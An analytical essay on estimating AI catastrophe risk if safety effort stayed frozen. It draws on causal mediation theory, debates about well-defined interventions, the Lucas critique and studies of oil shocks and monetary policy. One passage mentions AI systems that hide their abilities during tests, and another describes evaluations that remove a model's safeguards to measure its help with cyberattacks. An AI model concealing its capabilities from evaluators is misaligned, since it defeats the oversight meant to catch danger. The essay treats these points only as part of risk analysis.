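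Climate science has a similar figure. Ord notes that doubling carbon dioxide while keeping everything else fixed produces about 1.2°C of warming. This is easy to calculate, but water vapour, clouds and other feedbacks make the full figure higher and much harder to estimate. The 1.2°C figure is valid for the effect of carbon dioxide alone, but it is not a forecast of the warming. With AI, the response of safety effort presumably reduces the effect instead of adding to it, so a frozen-effort figure would be too high if used as a forecast.

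### Effort where it would have been anyway

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate the direct effects of an exposure from those that pass through an intermediate variable. They defined what they called the pure direct effect, which Pearl later renamed the natural direct effect. No one chooses a level for the intermediate variable. It keeps the value it would have had if the cause had not changed:

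$$\mathrm{NDE} = P[Y(c_1, E(c_0))] - P[Y(c_0, E(c_0))]$$

The second term is simply the risk at today's capability. The remaining part of the total effect passes through effort. Robins and Greenland call it the total indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{TIE} = P[Y(c_1, E(c_1))] - P[Y(c_1, E(c_0))]$$

Suppose the risk is 2% now, 30% with advanced AI and today's effort, and 12% with advanced AI and the effort it would prompt. The total effect of the advance is 12 − 2 = +10 percentage points. The direct effect is 30 − 2 = +28 points, and the effect through effort is 12 − 30 = −18 points. Safety work keeps the total down to +10, so someone who sees only that figure might wrongly conclude that advanced AI is moderately dangerous and that safety work can wait.

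Pearl cites a medical case with the same structure. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause thrombosis. Pearl considers the direct effect more useful for science in this case, because the total effect changes with marital status and anything else that affects the chance of pregnancy. In the AI case, the direct effect of +28 only partly describes the technology. It also depends on the level of effort, as the small model shows, so it may not hold in a country or decade where people respond differently.

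Richardson and Rotnitzky describe the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect as the fraction of the total that bypasses the intermediate variable. The ratio can't be read as a fraction when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, as they do here, where it is 2.8.

The split also depends on the order of the changes. Suppose today's AI would carry a 1% risk if people already made the safety effort that advanced AI would prompt. Raising effort first takes the risk from 2% to 1%, and raising capability then takes it from 1% to 12%. The total is still +10, but now +11 comes from capability and −1 from effort. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, give both decompositions and note that they generally differ unless the cause and the intermediate variable act independently of each other on the additive scale.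 In this example they don't, because extra effort removes one point of risk from today's AI and 18 points from advanced AI. "Safety effort prevents 18 points of risk" and "safety effort prevents one point" can both be correct, so a forecaster should say which capability level the figure refers to.

Pearl argues that natural effects matter for practical decisions too. For example, a firm may want to know what a decision would achieve if a competitor didn't find out about it and so didn't react. The AI counterpart is a developer that secretly builds a much stronger system. Capability rises, but everyone outside the company makes the same safety effort as they would have without the new system.

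If effort at today's capability, $E(c_0)$, is a single known number, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at that number. That condition roughly holds for the current year, whose budgets already exist, but not for a five-year estimate. Even if capabilities stood still, effort would depend on elections, recessions and accidents, so $E(c_0)$ would vary across possible futures.

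### Two worlds in one formula

The term $Y(c_1, E(c_0))$ is the outcome in a world where capabilities rise, with effort set to the level it would have in a world where they stand still. Statisticians call this a cross-world counterfactual. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain why no experiment on the cause and the intermediate variable can produce it. To observe the intermediate variable under the old conditions, the researcher has to keep those conditions, and so cannot apply the new ones to the same subject at the same time. Giving a patient both treatments in turn rarely solves the problem. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised trial that does this cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

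AI forecasters have only one Earth, so they can't run an experiment for any of these quantities. But the cross-world problem would remain even if they had thousands of Earths and could set capability and effort on each at random. Suppose that at today's capability, half of the Earths' populations choose low effort and half choose high, and that advanced AI leads to catastrophe on 40% of Earths when the experimenter imposes low effort and on 20% when the experimenter imposes high effort. To calculate the natural direct effect, the experimenter has to know whether the Earths that would have chosen low effort at today's capability are the same ones where low effort would lead to catastrophe under advanced AI. The experimenter can't find this out, because on an Earth with advanced AI, nobody can observe what effort its population would have chosen at today's capability.

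If the choice and the danger are unrelated, the risk is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%, as in the earlier example. Without that assumption, the experiment is compatible with any figure from 0% to 60%. If the experimenter assumes that more effort never causes a catastrophe, the range shrinks to 20–40%, and the direct effect is between 18 and 38 percentage points. The true figure could be well below 30% if people tend to choose low effort where alignment is easy, because low effort would then be enough to avoid catastrophe on many of the Earths that would choose it.

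The assumption that the choice and the danger are unrelated is called cross-world independence, and it may hold only among worlds that are alike in some respect, such as the difficulty of alignment. When it holds without any such grouping, and nothing else confounds the relationships, Pearl shows that

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \sum_e \{P(Y \mid c_1, e) - P(Y \mid c_0, e)\}\,P(e \mid c_0)$$

This is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how likely each level of effort is at today's capability. The formula needs only ordinary data, but according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), those data contain no information about the dependence that the formula's underlying assumption rules out.

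Robins and colleagues give an example in which the assumption fails and experiments would not reveal it. Ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, harms some patients' sight by provoking an immune reaction. In a trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and a clinic treats the reaction. Outside the trial there is no clinic, and villagers decide whether to take the drug. People who are keen on medical care take the drug more often outside the trial and use the clinic more often inside it, so what patients would have chosen outside the trial predicts how well they would do inside it. But inside the trial, chance decides who gets the drug, and outside it, keenness affects sight only through the choice to take the drug, because there is no clinic. A researcher who randomised both trial membership and the drug would therefore not detect the failure.

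AI could easily have the same structure. A government conscientious enough to fund safety work at today's capability might also make better use of emergency powers that it would gain only once AI became much stronger.

Incidents such as model theft are a further obstacle. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains that natural effects generally require that the cause not produce something that affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome. More capable AI makes the theft of a model more serious, and such a theft would both prompt more safety effort and put a dangerous system into criminals' hands. To compute the natural direct effect, a modeller would have to assume that the theft happens when calculating the danger but not when calculating the safety effort.

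Nabi and Benkeser describe one way around the cross-world problem. A pre-existing fact that the cause does not affect might show what the intermediate variable would have been. In AI, this could be a trait that always makes institutions neglect safety at today's capability, while institutions without it never neglect safety at any capability. Anyone who could observe this trait would know what safety effort would have been without the advance, and could average over controlled effects. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such conditions are plausible in most settings, and AI has no obvious candidate for such a trait.

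### Replacements that need only one world

Interventional effects replace the effort that a particular world would have made with a random draw from the efforts that such worlds make. If $E^*$ is a random draw from the distribution of $E(c_0)$, the interventional direct effect is

$$P[Y(c_1, E^*)] - P[Y(c_0, E^*)]$$

With thousands of Earths, the experimenter could measure this by tossing a coin to assign low or high effort. The risk with advanced AI would then be 30%, whether or not the Earths that would have chosen low effort are the ones where low effort is safer. Thefts and other incidents are also less of an obstacle. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses interventional effects in a leukaemia study for the same reason, since the exposure there affects a variable that influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome. Modellers who simulate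 AI futures and draw effort at random from a "no further progress" distribution are calculating an interventional effect, perhaps without realising it.

Interventional effects answer a different question from the original one. As Nabi and Benkeser explain, an interventional effect tells a policymaker what would happen if one distribution of the intermediate variable replaced another, and it need not describe how the cause actually works. They add that doctors would rarely carry out such a random regime. A government probably wouldn't set safety budgets by lottery either. The direct and indirect effects also add up to the difference in outcomes between two lotteries, not to the actual total effect. If people direct safety effort to where AI is most dangerous, assigning it by lottery loses that advantage, so the risk with advanced AI could be higher than the 12% in the example.

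Separable effects stay closer to the original question by splitting the cause into two parts. Robins and colleagues illustrate them with a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins in smoke cause them without affecting blood pressure. The natural direct effect of smoking then equals the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes compared with not smoking. This comparison doesn't require combining two counterfactual worlds, and a trial can test the calculation once such cigarettes are on sale.

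For AI, a modeller could split capability into a visible part $v$, which people see and react to, and a dangerous part $d$, which can cause a catastrophe. The separable direct effect is

$$P[Y(v = c_0, d = c_1)] - P[Y(v = c_0, d = c_0)]$$

and it describes a world where AI becomes much more dangerous but looks the same as it does today. Secret development comes close to this, and so would systems that hide their abilities during tests. The split requires that the visible part affects catastrophe only through effort, and that the dangerous part has no effect on effort. Both conditions are doubtful. Products that alarm the public also give criminals new tools, and dangerous systems tend to cause incidents that people notice. Nabi and Benkeser find such splits reasonable in carefully engineered settings such as vaccine trials, where one ingredient produces immunity and another the side effects,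 but more contentious elsewhere. A modeller who tries to split capability in this way at least has to say what would keep effort from responding, which the words "frozen safety effort" leave open.

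## Testing whether the freeze is a well-defined intervention

Setting effort to a constant in a model is easy, but whether doing so describes a possible change to the world depends on which quantity stays fixed, what keeps it fixed, whether the rest of the model still holds, how long the freeze could last, and what evidence could bear on the question.

Epidemiologists and philosophers have argued over similar questions for years, mostly about obesity, cholesterol and other states that doctors can't set directly. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) gives two conditions for a well-defined intervention. The effect of interest must be reasonably determinate under an ideal intervention, and researchers must have a reasonably unambiguous way to learn that effect from the intervention they actually have. Both conditions come in degrees and depend on the study's purpose,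 so a frozen-effort estimate can be precise enough for one use and too vague for another.

### Share, amount or knowledge

Consider a developer that uses 5 of its 100 units of computing power for safety, and whose total then grows to 800 units. The developer could truthfully say that its commitment to safety had not changed if it kept safety compute at 5% of the total, which would raise it to 40 units, or if it kept safety compute at 5 units, which would reduce its share to about 0.6%.

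If methods were frozen instead, the developer would run the same tests on every new model. These might cost more each time as models grow, and they would go out of date. Freezing knowledge is stranger, because researchers would have to keep working without learning anything new.

In the small model, the five-year risk depends heavily on what is frozen. If compute doubles every year along with capability, freezing the share makes effort double too, and the risk is 9.5%, the same as when people respond freely. Freezing the amount gives 22.7%, and freezing knowledge at its first-year level gives 46.2%.

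A forecaster who picks one unit may still be adding up unlike things. Dong's example is total cholesterol, which has two main components, one that promotes heart disease and one that protects against it. Two patients with the same total can have very different risks of heart disease, so "the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease" has no single value, even if the experimenter sets the total perfectly. Safety headcount is the same kind of total. A developer could move a hundred engineers from looking for signs of deception in its models to filtering rude language without changing the headcount. Poverty researchers face a similar difficulty. According to *Estimating the causal effects of income on health*, different definitions of income involve different causal pathways, so even unbiased studies of the same population should find different effects if they define income differently.

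Every useful variable lumps things together, and listing every safety researcher's tasks would be impractical. Lumping only causes problems when the parts have different effects on the outcome. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, uses exercise to explain how much detail is enough. A study of exercise has to specify its duration, intensity and type, but not whether people run around the park clockwise. For safety effort, it probably doesn't matter which data centre runs an experiment, but it does matter whether the experiment concerns deception or rude language. When the parts differ too much, Dong recommends dropping the total and using the parts as separate variables.

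Regulators would need a quantity that someone can check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 25%, on safety research, and that auditors with extensive access to the companies verify the share. But AI Futures Project expects auditors to struggle to tell safety research from other research, so it suggests that they check instead whether the company publishes the code and results. A forecaster could freeze the share of compute spent on published research without ambiguity, but that share doesn't quite measure safety effort, since a company could publish research that makes nothing safer.

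### What keeps effort low

Hernán and Robins imagine that a man called Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another he gains it by eating more, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. The question "What would happen if Zeus gained 20 kilograms?" therefore has no single answer. They conclude that a researcher has to specify how the change comes about, in enough detail that the remaining differences don't affect the outcome.

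Safety effort could likewise stay at one unit a year for many reasons, most of which would also change something else. The side effect sizes in the table below are invented.

| What keeps effort at one unit | Side effect | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the modeller's equation | None | 22.7% |
| A recession that cuts funding | Capability grows by 50% a year instead of doubling | 11.6% |
| Complacency | Developers release systems more carelessly, so each year's hazard rate is a quarter higher | 27.5% |
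| A legal cap on safety budgets | Frustrated researchers leave, and a fifth of existing knowledge disappears each year | 31.5% |
| A race between developers | Capability grows 2.5-fold each year | 39.4% |

The economist Stephen LeRoy calls the property missing here implementation neutrality. In *Implementation-Neutral Causation*, a 2016 article in *Economics and Philosophy*, he defines causation as implementation-neutral when every change in a model's external variables that moves the cause by a given amount has the same effect on the outcome. "The effect of the cause" has one value only when this condition holds.

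Effort does not meet this condition even in the small model, because the hazard rate after a cut in effort depends on what caused the cut. Suppose effort and capability have both reached 16 in the fifth year, with a hazard rate of 2%, and effort then falls to 8. If the cause is that donors have lost interest, capability stays at 16 and the hazard rate rises to 2.7%. If the cause is a chip shortage that halves capability, and effort falls because people have less to worry about, the hazard rate drops to 1.3%.

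In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) argues that a variable can have a well-defined effect without anyone specifying how to change it. He is replying to an earlier paper by Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who had argued that studies of obesity and death lack a well-defined effect because diet and exercise can lead to different death rates at the same body weight. Pearl answers that side effects belong to the diet or the exercise, and that setting obesity itself has a definite result in a causal model even if no doctor could do it. He compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, yet people talk sensibly about how pressure affects the ride. He argues that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on anything. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*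 makes the related complaint that epidemiologists could no longer study obesity or high blood pressure as causes, only interventions.

Pearl also shows what such a number is good for. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), he treats it as a limit on what real measures can achieve. If safety effort made no difference to risk, a forecaster could dismiss any measure that works only by raising effort, whatever its details. The number also helps to predict the effect of a real measure $I$ that affects catastrophe only through effort:

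$$P(Y \mid do(I)) = \sum_e P(e \mid do(I))\,P(Y \mid do(E = e))$$

Suppose a budget cut has a 60% chance of holding effort at one unit for five years and a 40% chance of holding it at two. The small model gives risks of 22.7% and 13.6% for these levels, so the risk after the cut is about 19%. But the formula leaves out every side effect in the table, so a forecaster would have to add those separately.

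Pearl's reply works better for tyre pressure than for safety effort. Dong gives two reasons why studies of the same cause might disagree. Their methods of changing the cause may have side effects, or the cause may be a mixture of different things. Pearl has an answer only to the first problem. Air at a given pressure pushes on the tyre in the same way however it got there, but a safety team with a frozen budget may do different work depending on why the budget is frozen. A complacent company might keep the projects that please customers, whereas a company in a race might keep the ones that take the least time. The reason for the freeze then changes what a unit of effort consists of, which can't be set aside as a side effect. Hernán therefore seems to have the stronger argument for a broad measure of effort, and Pearl for a narrow one, such as the computing power that a company spends on one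 set of tests.

### Whether the other equations survive

The freeze meets the modularity requirement only if safety work does not itself make AI more capable, and much of it does.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call these gains capabilities externalities. One of their examples is training on human preferences, which some researchers pursue for safety. Because users prefer smarter models, this training can also make models smarter. Making a model more truthful can also make it more capable, because it can become more truthful by getting more answers right as well as by being more honest about what it believes. Gains in capability may also improve safety, since a model that better predicts the consequences of its actions can do more but may also cause fewer accidents.

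AI Futures Project gives a rough figure for the spillover from safety research to capabilities. It considers a future in which AI has fully automated software engineering and the law requires companies to spend 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety, leaving 5% for capability research. It assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. Safety work would then account for half of all capability research, so a company that stopped it and left the compute idle would also slow its capability progress considerably.

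Some safety work avoids this problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot how well image-recognition models detect unusual inputs against their ordinary accuracy. Detection and accuracy tend to rise together, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. A forecaster could freeze work on such methods and reasonably leave the capability equation unchanged.

AI systems also do safety research, so capability belongs in the equation for knowledge. Suppose effort stays at one unit, but the knowledge each unit produces grows with the square root of capability. The five-year risk then falls from 22.7% to 15.1%. To keep the risk at 22.7%, a forecaster would have to freeze the safety researchers' tools as well, and imagine a company where capability researchers use the newest systems while safety researchers use old ones.

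The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety work may do more than speed capabilities up a little. *AI Safety* (2024), their paper on the subject, begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. AI, they argue, could be in the same position:

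1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. The authors present this as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that most readers will want to reject. They exclude measures such as sterilising surgical instruments from the argument, because sterilising the instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

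They consider three replies. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precision that causing harm does not. They add that even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad stretch may be enough for failure. Other critics propose limiting the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles and may delay failures until AI is more powerful. Holists argue against focusing on the first failure, since people might learn from it or the benefits of AI might outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that even if people learn from a failure, the same reasoning applies to the next climb, and they consider the benefits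 too speculative to rely on.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, and the cumulative hazard shows when that premise holds. If the hazard rate starts at 2% a year and halves every year, the cumulative hazard over all time is only 0.04, and the chance of a failure ever happening is 3.9%. If fallible people and equipment keep the rate from ever falling below, say, 0.1% a year, failure is eventually certain. But at 0.1% a year, the chance of failure within a century is only 9.5%, and most risk estimates extend no further than that. The premise is more plausible for a disaster with 10,000 deaths than for human extinction, but it is far from obvious in either case.

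The freeze has a problem even if the authors are wrong about whether to do safety work, because the problem arises if effort affects capability at all. They mention another way it could, which is that AI will attract more funding and advance faster if it seems safe. In the small model, suppose that capability grows 1.8-fold a year when effort stays at one unit, because safety work no longer helps to make products that sell. The five-year risk is then 17.6% instead of 22.7%.

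A modeller can repair the equations by letting effort influence capability and capability influence knowledge. The freeze can then be calculated again, but the forecaster has to estimate both influences and can no longer assume that capabilities advance as they otherwise would have. Keeping the original capability path requires another intervention, such as government funding for whatever capability research the missing safety work used to support. Economists would recognise the problem from the Lucas critique, a warning that relationships observed under one policy may not hold under another.

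### How long people could fail to react

In the small model, normal effort over the five years is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. A freeze at one unit removes none of that effort in the first year, half in the second and fifteen sixteenths by the fifth. With the earlier response function $E = C + U$, the background alarm $U$ would have to be 0, −1, −3, −7 and −15. A single event in the first year, such as a cancelled grant, can't produce this series, because whatever holds effort down has to get stronger every year.

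Meanwhile the hazard rate rises from 2% to 10.7%, and people presumably see more accidents. Suppose the chance that they fail to react, given that they have not reacted already, is 50% in the second year, 30% in the third, 10% in the fourth and 5% in the fifth. The chance that they never react is then 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300.

An improbable supposition can still be clear. Dong cites Woodward's example of how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away. Perhaps nothing could move the moon without disturbing the tides in other ways, but Newtonian mechanics still determines what the distance alone would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of a society that watches a technology become five times as dangerous and spends nothing extra on safety. A forecaster has to invent a reason for the unchanged spending, and that reason can affect other parts of the forecast. If a government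 is censoring news of accidents, researchers can't learn from them either. If the public has noticed the danger and given up, people may not help during an emergency.

People who feel pressure to react but can't spend more on safety research may instead stop buying AI products, sue developers or oppose new data centres. A forecaster who counts all of this as safety effort has to freeze it too, which makes the supposition even stranger. Otherwise, these reactions will probably slow capabilities, and the model needs an equation for that effect.

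People sometimes ignore growing dangers. Governments took decades to restrict asbestos after doctors had linked it to lung disease. Something similar could happen with AI, especially if the harm is slow or hard to trace. In that case, effort stays low because people respond weakly, and the forecaster doesn't need to freeze anything. Low effort is then a prediction about the response function, which other people can dispute by pointing to what developers and governments have done so far.

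Over a few months the problem mostly disappears. Organisations set budgets in advance and hiring takes time, so effort normally stays the same until the next budget.

### What evidence could bear on the answer

Hernán and Robins explain that researchers can learn the effect of a treatment from data only if some comparable people receive it and others don't, a condition called positivity. If doctors give a new heart to every patient in critical condition, their records don't show how such patients would fare without one. Likewise, if people always raise safety effort when AI becomes more capable, the records contain no years with highly capable AI and low safety effort.

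The flat hazard rate of 2% fitted such records perfectly but understated the risk under a freeze. Other equations fit them just as well but overstate that risk. In the small model, $h_t = 0.08 \times (C_t/S_t)^2$ also gives 2% every year when effort keeps pace with capability, but with effort frozen at one unit it gives a five-year risk of 59.7% instead of 22.7%. More years of the same kind of data would not distinguish between these equations.

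Dong notes that direct effects are especially prone to this. Researchers may be able to define the total effect of a person's sex on their choice of college major, but to find the direct effect they would have to hold bias about the sexes fixed. Dong doubts that they can fully do this, since all their data come from societies with such bias. A frozen-effort estimate faces the same problem, since every observation comes from a society that responds.

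Experiments on the whole of society would not be easy to interpret either, even if someone could run them. A government might alternate years of high and low safety effort and compare the results. But *Causal Inference* points out that such crossover experiments require one period's treatment to have no effect on the next. Safety effort builds up knowledge, so a year of high effort would make the following year safer too.

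Testing a model with its safeguards removed is a freeze that developers can carry out. A developer switches off the filters around a model, or uses a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and measures how much the model helps with, for example, a cyberattack. Suppose the model completes 4 of 200 harmful tasks with its safeguards on and 50 without them (again, invented numbers), so removing them raises its success rate from 2% to 25%. The developer knows exactly what changed, can repeat the test, and can quickly restore the safeguards.

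Even this test can change more than the safeguards. Switching off an external filter leaves the model unchanged, but leaving out the refusal training creates a somewhat different model, which may also differ in ways unrelated to refusals. The test also shows only what one model can do in a laboratory, not what would happen if every developer removed its safeguards for five years, since criminals and police would both have time to adapt.

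Pearl would reply that claims about impossible interventions can still be tested indirectly. If a model implies that two measurements should be unrelated, or that two ways of calculating an effect should agree, researchers can check. They can also experiment on variables they control. For example, a funder could test the knowledge equation by giving extra computing power to randomly chosen safety teams and seeing how much more they learn. AI Futures Project's proposal could supply another kind of evidence, because it would start with a minimum safety share of about 5% and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rule seemed to be working. These tests would make a short extrapolation more credible, especially one close to levels of effort people have already tried. They would reveal much less about a world with sixteen times today's capability and no more than today's effort.

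### Short freezes and long ones

Suppose a developer keeps its safety compute at 5 units for the next twelve months because its board has already approved the budget. This is a well-defined intervention. Safety compute has a unit, and an ordinary budget decision sets the amount. One company's safety work has little influence on how fast the whole industry advances. A year is short enough that nobody has to behave oddly to keep the amount fixed, and the developer has records of what its safety teams achieved with similar budgets. However, we can learn little from this intervention about the total risk from AI, because everyone else goes on responding.

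A law that keeps the safety share at 25% for every American frontier developer for three years is a harder case. It still has a unit and a means, and auditors could enforce it. But safety work on that scale would noticeably advance capabilities, so the forecaster needs to estimate the spillover. A serious accident might also lead Congress to change the law before the three years end. If the model includes both the spillover and the possible change in the law, the forecast is usable, at least as an estimate of what this law would do.

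Very little of this holds when a forecaster freezes all of society's safety effort for decades. No single unit covers researchers, regulators, journalists and voters, and nobody can name an event that would hold them all in place while the danger grew. Pearl himself observes that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of possible results unless one adds further assumptions. "Keep everyone's effort low somehow" is the same kind of instruction, and its results in the small model range from 11.6% for the recession to 39.4% for the race. The forecaster can still calculate 22.7% by replacing one equation, but that figure comes from the only row of the table in which nothing in the world is keeping effort low.

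## What happened when economists and epidemiologists switched off a response

Central banks usually raise interest rates after a jump in oil prices, and people usually have less contact with others when a dangerous disease is spreading. Economists and epidemiologists have estimated what would happen without these responses. Their estimates had the same weakness as frozen-effort estimates of AI risk, but both fields had plenty of data to find the errors and correct some.

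### Oil prices without a central bank

In the three decades before 1995, essentially every US recession followed both a rise in oil prices and an interest rate increase by the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. Bernanke, Gertler and Watson (1997), in *Systematic Monetary Policy and the Effects of Oil Price Shocks*, tried to separate the two causes by asking what an oil shock would do if the Federal Reserve did not react to it.

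They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables. Their model had seven variables, including output, prices, oil and the federal funds rate (the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers), and they fitted it to monthly data from 1965 to 1995. They then simulated the same oil shock twice. In one run, the funds rate followed its usual equation and rose. In the other, they held it where it would have been without the shock. They took the difference in output between the runs as the contribution of the central bank's response. In the terms used earlier for AI, the second run gives a natural direct effect, with oil as the cause and the interest rate as the intermediate variable.

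Most of the damage disappeared when the simulation held the funds rate flat. In one version, the central bank's response accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the lost output. With a flat rate, the simulated economy of 1979–83 had a modest slowdown instead of a serious recession, though inflation was higher.

The simplest way to hold the rate flat comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Christopher Sims and Tao Zha. In the interest-rate equation, the modeller adds a surprise each month just large enough to cancel the central bank's usual response. The people in the model keep expecting the bank to return to its usual response, and are surprised each month when it doesn't. Sims and Zha thought this was acceptable for departures from usual policy that were not too large or too long, because people take time to learn that policy has changed.

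Hamilton and Herrera (2000), in *Oil Shocks and Aggregate Macroeconomic Behavior*, examined the surprise rate changes needed to hold the funds rate flat. After a 10% rise in oil prices, the rate would normally go up by about 0.8 percentage points within a year. To keep it flat over four years, the modeller had to add a surprise cut every month from the eleventh on, 36 in a row. If people forecast sensibly, surprise increases should be about as common as surprise cuts, so a run of 36 cuts would be about as likely as a fair coin landing tails 36 times in a row, which is about one in 69 billion. Hamilton and Herrera also doubted that the Federal Reserve could have kept the rate 9 percentage points below its actual 1974 level, because creating money lowers interest rates at first but the resulting inflation pushes them up again.

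Levi objects in *Can Monetary Policy Mitigate The Effects of Oil Shocks?* that only part of the 9-point rise was a response to oil, so the central bank would have had to suppress only that part. This fairly corrects the size of the intervention, but it doesn't resolve the problem posed by the 36 consecutive cuts.

Sims raised a related problem in a comment published alongside Bernanke and colleagues' work. With the rate fixed, prices in the simulations rose explosively, and anyone watching would conclude that the policy couldn't last. Bernanke and colleagues had tried to improve on the monthly surprises by assuming that bond traders knew about the flat rate from the start, while everybody else behaved as before. Sims thought this was backwards, since bond traders would probably be the first to see that the policy was unsustainable. He would have preferred smaller or slower interest-rate responses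 to none.

The dispute was also about how oil shocks affect output. Earlier studies had found that the shocks do most of their damage three or four quarters later, but Bernanke and colleagues' equations included only seven months of lags. When Hamilton and Herrera extended the lags to twelve months, the effect of oil on output roughly doubled. With the longer lags, holding the rate flat did little to prevent the downturn and nearly doubled the effect on prices. According to Levi, Bernanke and colleagues replied in 2004 with a simulation that used four quarters of lags and kept the rate flat for only one year. In that simulation, the central bank's response explained about half of the loss in output.

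Bernanke and colleagues also compared the Federal Reserve's actual responses to oil shocks over three decades, which didn't require imagining a central bank that doesn't react. Output fell most after the shocks of 1976–85, when the Fed raised rates most aggressively, and least in 1986–95, when it hardly reacted. Ten years is a short sample, though, and the one major shock of 1986–95 came when banks were weak and consumers gloomy. Kilian and Lewis, in *Does the Fed Respond to Oil Price Shocks?*, later found no evidence that the Fed responded systematically to oil price shocks after 1987. If they are right, switching off the response in a model of more recent decades would make little difference.

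### Why behaviour changes with the rule

A long run of surprises is a problem because people learn from it. The economist Robert Lucas had argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model's equations describe the decisions of people who have expectations about the future, including future policy. If the government starts to follow a different rule, people change their expectations and then their decisions, so the equations change too. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, means that a model may forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for comparing that policy with another.

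One of Lucas's examples is household spending. Suppose that households spend a fraction $k$ of the income they regard as permanent and ignore temporary gains and losses. If an economist plots spending against current income, the slope is

$$k \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{permanent income})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{permanent income}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{temporary income})}$$

With $k = 0.9$ and 90% of the variation in income permanent, households spend 81 cents of each extra dollar on average. If the government then hands out one-off bonuses at random until half the variation is temporary, this average falls to 45 cents. The 81-cent figure was correct for the past, but an economist who used it to predict how much the bonuses would raise spending would badly overestimate the increase.

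Lucas also criticised feeding "arbitrary" future paths of policy into a model. He thought that finding someone's best decision under arbitrary paths of future prices was not even a well-formulated problem, because the decision depends on what the person believes about those prices. A frozen effort path has the same problem, because whether a developer speeds up, slows down or lobbies for regulation depends partly on how much safety work it expects from others, and a list of effort levels by date doesn't include those expectations.

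In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) developed a test for when a modeller can safely ignore these changes in expectations. In their model, the central bank occasionally switches between two regimes, one with low growth of the money supply and one with high growth. The public can't see the regime and has to infer it from the bank's actions. The old equations still work after an ordinary surprise, which barely changes people's beliefs about the regime, but they fail after a series of surprises unusual enough to convince people that the regime has changed.

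The test divides the predicted effect of the whole series by the typical size of such effects in the past. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if the result is not close to 2 standard deviations. If every surprise has the same lasting effect, $n$ surprises of $a$ standard deviations each have a total effect of $na$. Random surprises partly cancel out, so their typical total is only $\sqrt{n}$, and the score is

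$$Z = \frac{na}{\sqrt{n}} = a\sqrt{n}$$

A single surprise of 1.5 standard deviations scores 1.5 and is probably modest, while a surprise of 0.5 standard deviations repeated for 36 months scores 3. Leeper and Zha likewise found that a small, persistent intervention is more likely to make a model unreliable than a large, brief one.

Many of the options that the Federal Reserve routinely considers pass the test, but the flat rate of the 1970s fails it. Hamilton and Herrera applied a version of the test to the 1973–74 oil shock and found that the flat rate moved output by about 5% after four years, while a modest policy could have moved it by no more than about 2%. The flat rate for the 1990 shock only just failed.

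A model with a low score can still be wrong, and the test is of little use for changes that people see coming. Chemla and Hennessy (2021), in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, study models that are meant to guide policy but in which people think policy will never change. Their main example is the 2017 cut in the US corporate tax rate. Companies that expected the cut had less reason to borrow, because interest payments would save them less tax. An economist who ignored this would attribute the low borrowing to fear of bankruptcy and, in Chemla and Hennessy's calibration, overstate the costs of bankruptcy eightfold. The two suggest repeating the calculation until the model recommends the policy that people in it expect.

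### A new rule that people expect

Sims and Zha's method makes policy follow a new rule in every period, but people in the model never expect it. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) showed how to correct this using only evidence gathered under the old rule.

In a two-year example with invented numbers, an oil shock by itself lowers output by 1% in each year. The central bank's rule is to raise interest rates by 2 points in both years. Each point lowers output by 0.5% in the year it applies. Each point that firms expect for next year also lowers output by 0.5% this year, because they postpone investment.

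| Policy after the oil shock | Output this year | Output next year |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | −3% | −2% |
| Flat rate, as a new surprise each year | −2% | −1% |
| Flat rate, expected from the start | −1% | −1% |

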